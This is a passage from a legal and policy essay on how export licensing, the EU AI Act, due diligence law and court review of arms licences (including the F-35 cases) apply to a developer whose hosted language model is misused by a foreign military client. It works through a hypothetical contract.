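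Pietropaoli's weakest claim is that a company could risk "silent" complicity merely by doing business in Israel, paying taxes there and failing to distance itself from the abuses. This might damage the company's reputation, and the UN commentary recognises that people also use "complicity" in a non-legal sense. But ordinary taxes seem very unlikely to have the substantial effect that the opinion itself requires.

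### Should companies defer to governments?

The opposing view is that a company should supply its government for any lawful military purpose and let the government decide what is lawful. A government has military lawyers and classified intelligence, and voters can remove it from office. If executives could veto particular operations, a few unelected people would control how a country defends itself. The Pentagon used much the same reasoning when it demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of Claude.

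Bruun and Goussac doubt that suppliers know enough about IHL, which lends this argument some support. But they recommend that states test suppliers' claims independently and require suppliers to disclose information relevant to IHL, and they do not conclude that companies should simply defer.

Under the Guiding Principles, a company should not defer completely to states, because its responsibility does not depend on whether a state meets its own obligations. Where national law conflicts with human rights, the company should obey the law while respecting those rights as far as it can. If State H ordered D to supply State M, D would have less freedom to refuse, but it could still object and ask for safeguards.

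Deference is reasonable when the question is whether one strike caused excessive civilian harm, since D cannot know what the commander knew, but less so when a company has evidence of repeated attacks on civilians. It is also more reasonable toward a developer's own government than toward a foreign client. Here D would be deferring to State M, the government accused of the abuse, or to State H, which may never have examined the account. D could ask State H for its view, but a reassuring answer would not automatically protect D's staff from prosecution if their own evidence contradicted it.

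In month 9, D can suspend the intelligence unit for using the service outside the agreed purpose, if the contract allows it. This ground is simpler because D does not have to decide whether State M is fighting lawfully.

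## Export licences and regulation of AI services

Besides recommending the UN Guiding Principles to its companies, a host state can require official review before a sale, attach conditions, and withdraw permission when the facts change. Governments have long controlled arms exports this way, and Roscini argues that Common Article 1 obliges them to assess the risk before they authorise exports of military AI. But most licensing law concerns things that cross a border, so State H may have no licence to grant or refuse when State M's ministry buys access to a model that stays on Developer D's servers.

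### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 sets common rules for licensing exports of conventional weapons. More than 110 states have joined it. The United States signed but never ratified, and in 2019 it told the UN that it did not intend to become a party.

Article 6 imposes an outright ban on authorising a transfer if the state knows, at the time, that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks directed against civilians or certain other war crimes. The treaty does not define knowledge, so lawyers can make most of the same arguments about it as they do about Article 16 of the ILC's articles.

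If Article 6 does not forbid an export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess whether the buyer could use the arms to commit or facilitate a serious violation of IHL or human rights law, and whether safeguards could reduce that risk. The state must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains. Some governments read that phrase as meaning a substantial risk, while others weigh the danger against the export's expected benefit to peace and security. If the state learns something new after granting the licence, the treaty only encourages it to reassess the licence.

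If the treaty covered D's model, the press report in month 6 would probably not give State H the knowledge that triggers the ban. But State H would have to weigh the report before granting a new licence. It would have no firm duty under Article 7 to reopen a licence granted before the report.

The Arms Trade Treaty almost certainly does not cover a language model accessed through an API. It covers eight categories of weapon, from battle tanks to small arms, along with their ammunition and the parts from which a buyer could assemble them. It does not mention software. A guidance program is exported with the missile that contains it, but API access to a language model is not a part from which a buyer could assemble a weapon.

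States may control more than the treaty requires, and EU members do. Their common military list includes software specially designed or modified for military use, even if the seller sends it electronically. They must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the item to commit serious violations of IHL. The list could cover a version of the model that D had retrained to direct State M's artillery, but it does not cover the version D sells to everyone.

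### The EU's cyber-surveillance clause

EU Regulation 2021/821 requires an export licence for listed dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. General-purpose models are not on the list, but the regulation can also require a licence for unlisted items because of what the buyer intends to do with them.

Article 5, the clause closest to the example contract, covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or IHL. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities have told it about such an intended use. If the exporter is "aware, according to its due diligence findings" of the intended use, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion.

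D's model would fall outside this clause, even though ranking intercepted civilian calls seems to be exactly the kind of use the clause is meant to control. The clause applies to cyber-surveillance items, which their maker must have "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people through their data. The Eagle system that Amesys sold to Libya would easily meet that definition. D designed its model to handle text of every kind, and a client's later decision to feed it intercepted calls does not change the design. If D's engineers built the intelligence unit a tool for searching and ranking the calls, that tool would be much closer to the definition, but the underlying model would still fall outside it.

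The knowledge requirement is also fairly demanding. In its 2024 guidelines, the European Commission wrote that awareness means positive knowledge of the intended misuse, not a mere possibility. It added that exporters should take steps to find out, but the guidelines are not binding. The duty also concerns items that an exporter "proposes to export", so if D had shipped a surveillance program in month 1, the clause would not clearly oblige it to report what it learned in month 9.

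Article 4 of the same regulation covers unlisted items for military use, but only in countries under an arms embargo. It defines military use mainly as building items into weapons or producing weapons with them, so ranking calls would probably not count. Article 9 is more useful to a government because it lets a member state require licences for unlisted dual-use items on grounds of public security or human rights. If State H is in the EU, it could put certain models on a national list without waiting for the EU to list them.

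### What US exporters must know

The US Export Administration Regulations set a lower threshold for knowledge than Article 16 does. They define knowledge to include both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. The authorities may infer this awareness when an exporter consciously disregards or wilfully avoids facts, and official guidance tells exporters not to "self-blind".

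On the earlier base-rate figures, a flag after the press report made misuse 95 or 51 per cent likely, depending on the classifier. By any ordinary reading, 95 per cent is a high probability, but 51 per cent hardly is. Even so, an exporter that stopped at the 51 per cent figure and refused to read the flagged prompts would invite the inference of wilful avoidance.

This definition matters only where another rule makes knowledge relevant. The military end-use rules require a licence for exports to the armed forces of certain countries, including China and Russia. They cover a list of items for China and everything subject to the regulations for Russia. A stricter rule on military intelligence covers everything subject to the regulations, for a somewhat different group of countries. Under a related rule, US companies and citizens need a licence to perform "any contract, service, or employment"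 that they know may assist a military intelligence body in those countries, whether or not they export anything.

If State M were on that list and D were American, D would need a licence to serve the intelligence unit once it knew who the user was. The companion rule would apply whether or not API access counts as an export. But the list follows American security interests, so a US ally that bombed civilians would not appear on it.

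### Is remote access an export?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, long held that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside its regulations. It also held that a company did not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

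That position makes sense if the purpose of control is to stop others from possessing an item, because a client who uses a model remotely doesn't possess it. It makes much less sense if the purpose is to stop a harmful use, because State M's intelligence unit gets the same ranked list whether the model runs on its own computers or on servers in State H.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department departed from its old position, at least for one company. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The directive is hard to reconcile with the advisory opinions. It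 is also good evidence that a host state can stop an AI service almost immediately, although an order this broad cuts off every customer, including hospitals and translators. An order naming one ministry would avoid this problem, since D already knows which account to close.

The next change, in November, concerned chips. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will give significant computing power to firms based in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. BIS decides applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. A foreign data centre that takes on such clients later needs a licence at that point.

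Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

A firm could train a capable model with that much power, but an intelligence unit could rank many phone calls with far less. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres that already serve such clients have 90 days to obtain a licence. It regulates what happens to the chips and does not classify the use of a hosted model as an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that it narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

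Congress may let BIS license remote access in the same way as exports. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that officials would first have to determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) described the bill as still moving through Congress on 30 July. The think tank IAPS, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, objects that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. Even a broader version would only extend existing controls to remote access, so BIS would still have to decide which models to control.

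US export rules currently list very few AI models, if any, as controlled items. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced licensing for the weights of closed models, which developers keep private (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the category for model weights. Any replacement might face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system either way.

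EU law defines an export more broadly, to include "making available in an electronic form" software or technology to someone outside the EU. The text does not settle whether it is enough that a client can use a hosted model whenever it likes, or whether the client must be able to obtain the software itself.

| Delivery mode | US law in late 2026 | EU dual-use law |
|---|---|---|
| API | Not an export on the position BIS has long held; the June directive points the other way | Unclear |
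| Dedicated cloud | Sending the model to servers abroad is an export; the client's remote use generally is not | Sending it outside the EU is an export; remote use is unclear |
| Isolated network abroad | An export, but it needs a licence only if the destination, user or use triggers a rule | An export, but it needs a licence only if a list or catch-all clause applies |
| Weights published for everyone | Generally outside the regulations | Generally outside the list-based controls |

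The table shows that licensing coverage is almost the opposite of what a duty to prevent would require. Delivery to an isolated network is at least an export, and officials can examine it once. D and State H could intervene every day in the use of an API, but this is where it is least clear in law whether there is anything to license. Published weights fall almost entirely outside licensing, although nobody can recall them.

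A state can avoid having to determine whether a prompt crossed a border by regulating the AI service directly. The EU did this in October 2025, when it added AI services to its sanctions on Russia. But sanctions require a political decision about a particular country, and in the EU that decision must be unanimous.

### The AI Act and the due diligence directive

The EU's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if a private company supplies them. The Act therefore imposes no duty to prevent misuse of those systems. EU governments wanted to keep control of defence, and they argued that international humanitarian law was the better framework for it.

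D remains subject to parts of the Act if it also sells its model to businesses in the EU, because the model is then not exclusively military. Providers of the largest models have additional duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must test such a model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

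These duties concern systemic risks "at Union level". If State M is outside the EU, unlawful strikes on its neighbours are not obviously such a risk. The Act also makes nobody responsible for considering which clients D should refuse.

The hacking variant fits much better. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists offensive cyber capabilities among four risks that providers must always assess. It also calls for providers to submit a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the hackers disabled hospitals in the EU, D would have to tell the AI Office. However, the code is voluntary, and a provider that has not signed it may show compliance in other ways.

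The EU's corporate due diligence directive, also from 2024, requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their "chain of activities". This chain extends upstream to the suppliers of a company's suppliers, but downstream it covers only distribution, transport and storage of the company's products by its business partners. An early proposal went further, but the final text leaves out what customers do with a product. It also excludes distribution of arms and dual-use goods once a government has authorised their export.

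In February 2026 the EU weakened the directive further, removing its common rule on civil liability. From July 2029 it will apply to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above 1.5 billion euros, and to foreign companies with that turnover inside the EU. Some important AI developers would be too small to fall under it.

The only argument left to victims of a covered developer would be that the harm arose from D's own operations, because with an API the ranking takes place on D's servers. The directive also applies to a company's own operations, so on this argument the limits on customers' use would not matter. D would answer that this turns every use of a hosted service into the host's operation. The victims' argument is untested, and it would fail completely for an isolated network.

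### How far courts review a licence: the F-35 cases

When a government licenses an export, victims and campaigners can ask a court to review the decision. For example, Dutch and British courts had to decide whether their governments could keep supplying parts for the F-35, an American fighter aircraft that Israel has flown over Gaza. Several countries make or store these parts, which move through a shared international pool.

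A general permit from 2016 allowed F-35 parts to be exported from a warehouse at Woensdrecht air base in the Netherlands. Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum sued to stop deliveries to Israel. In February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel would use the aircraft for serious violations of international humanitarian law, and ordered the state to stop the deliveries within seven days. On 3 October 2025 the Supreme Court held that the appeal judges should not have assessed that risk themselves. It ordered the minister to assess it within six weeks, applying the clear-risk test properly, and left the export ban in place in the meantime.

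In September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 export licences because it found a clear risk that Israel might use the items for serious violations of international humanitarian law. It exempted F-35 parts going to the shared pool, arguing that it could not cut off Israel without disrupting the whole fleet and endangering international security. The Palestinian organisation Al-Haq challenged the exemption, but the High Court dismissed the claim on 30 June 2025. The judges held that such a sensitive question of defence policy belonged to ministers, who answer to Parliament, and that the court could not enforce treaties that Parliament had not made part of domestic law. The Court of Appeal later refused Al-Haq permission to appeal.

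| | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| What the government argued | The old permit remained valid, and stopping deliveries would harm relations with allies | The risk was real, but the F-35 programme outweighed it |
| Who decides whether the risk is too great | The minister, applying the legal test | Ministers, who answer to Parliament |
| What the final ruling required | A new assessment within six weeks | Nothing |

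The Dutch ruling is the more useful of the two for AI because a general permit resembles an open API account, with deliveries continuing for years without a new decision. If State H had licensed D's account and its courts followed the Dutch approach, victims could ask a judge after month 6 to make the minister reconsider the licence, but they could not expect the judge to close the account. They might obtain even less under the British approach, although Britain's Court of Appeal had required ministers in 2019 to assess Saudi Arabia's past strikes properly.

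Neither case helps if no licence is required. Aircraft parts are on every military list, so exporting them requires a licence, and campaigners could challenge the licensing decision. State H makes no comparable decision when D can sell API access without a licence, so a court would first have to find that the state should have required one.

### A licence for the example contract

If State H requires licences for AI services supplied to the armed forces, police and intelligence agencies of other states, the duty to obtain one should depend on the client, not the declared purpose. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) excludes logistics from its definition of military AI because most support functions do not raise the same legal concerns. That is sensible for a study of how armies should buy AI, but in a licensing law the same exclusion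 would exempt D's contract at signing, since State M asked only for translation and logistics.

They also point out that the contract determines what a supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for which failures. State H could therefore approve the sale only if the contract contains certain terms. The periods in this table are suggestions.

| Term | What it would require | Legal basis in late 2026 |
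|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | The ministry names the units with access and promises to use the model only for translation and logistics | Common in arms and dual-use licences, but no general rule clearly requires a licence for API access |
| Change of use | D obtains new permission before it serves another unit or purpose | The US has a similar rule for chips in foreign data centres; none for models |
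| Records | D keeps the ministry's traffic for 12 months, and approved staff open it only after a flag or credible allegation | No export rule requires D to keep prompts; D and the ministry can agree to it |
| Reporting | D tells the licensing office within three days of finding credible signs of a prohibited use | EU law requires notification for intended misuse of cyber-surveillance items; nothing comparable for general models |
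| Suspension | D suspends the unit concerned at once, and the licensing office decides within 14 days whether to revoke the licence | EU and US authorities can suspend licences they have issued; D needs the right in its contract |

If D delivers the model itself, an EU host state could probably impose these terms now through a national list under Article 9. For API access, it would need either the broad reading of "making available" or a new statute. In the United States, the Remote Access Security Act would provide clearer authority than the June directive did. The closest US proposal on reporting is the Cloud Security Act. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), two members of Congress introduced it in June to let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Reporting would be voluntary, and the bill is about China's access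 to computing power, so D would have no duty to report State M's ranking.

With such a licence, D would have had to open the ministry's records in month 6, when the press report appeared. D would have had all the traffic since signing, not just the last 30 days. If the records showed the ranking, State H would have been told within three days and D would have suspended the unit, about four months before the strikes. State H could no longer claim to know only what the press had reported. Leaving the licence in force would then be a deliberate choice, and State H would risk complicity. Some governments may dislike the system for that reason.

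State M would also object, because few defence ministries will accept a foreign company keeping a year of their traffic, and a ministry that can buy elsewhere may do so. State H could reduce this problem by letting the ministry and a neutral third party hold the encryption key jointly, with the third party releasing it only on the conditions in the licence. State H could also agree common terms with the other states that host leading developers.

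D can neither keep the records nor suspend the unit on an isolated network. The licence would have to either assign those duties to the ministry, subject to inspections, or require a model that runs only with a digital key that D renews every 30 days. The key would give D back some control, but it could also disable a lawful defence during a war, and the Pentagon's reaction to Anthropic suggests that buyers would object to it.

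The hacking group, posing as an ordinary business client, would never apply for this licence. For that case, State H would instead need to require identity checks before a new account can run long automated tasks against outside networks, and require serious incidents to be reported wherever the victims are.
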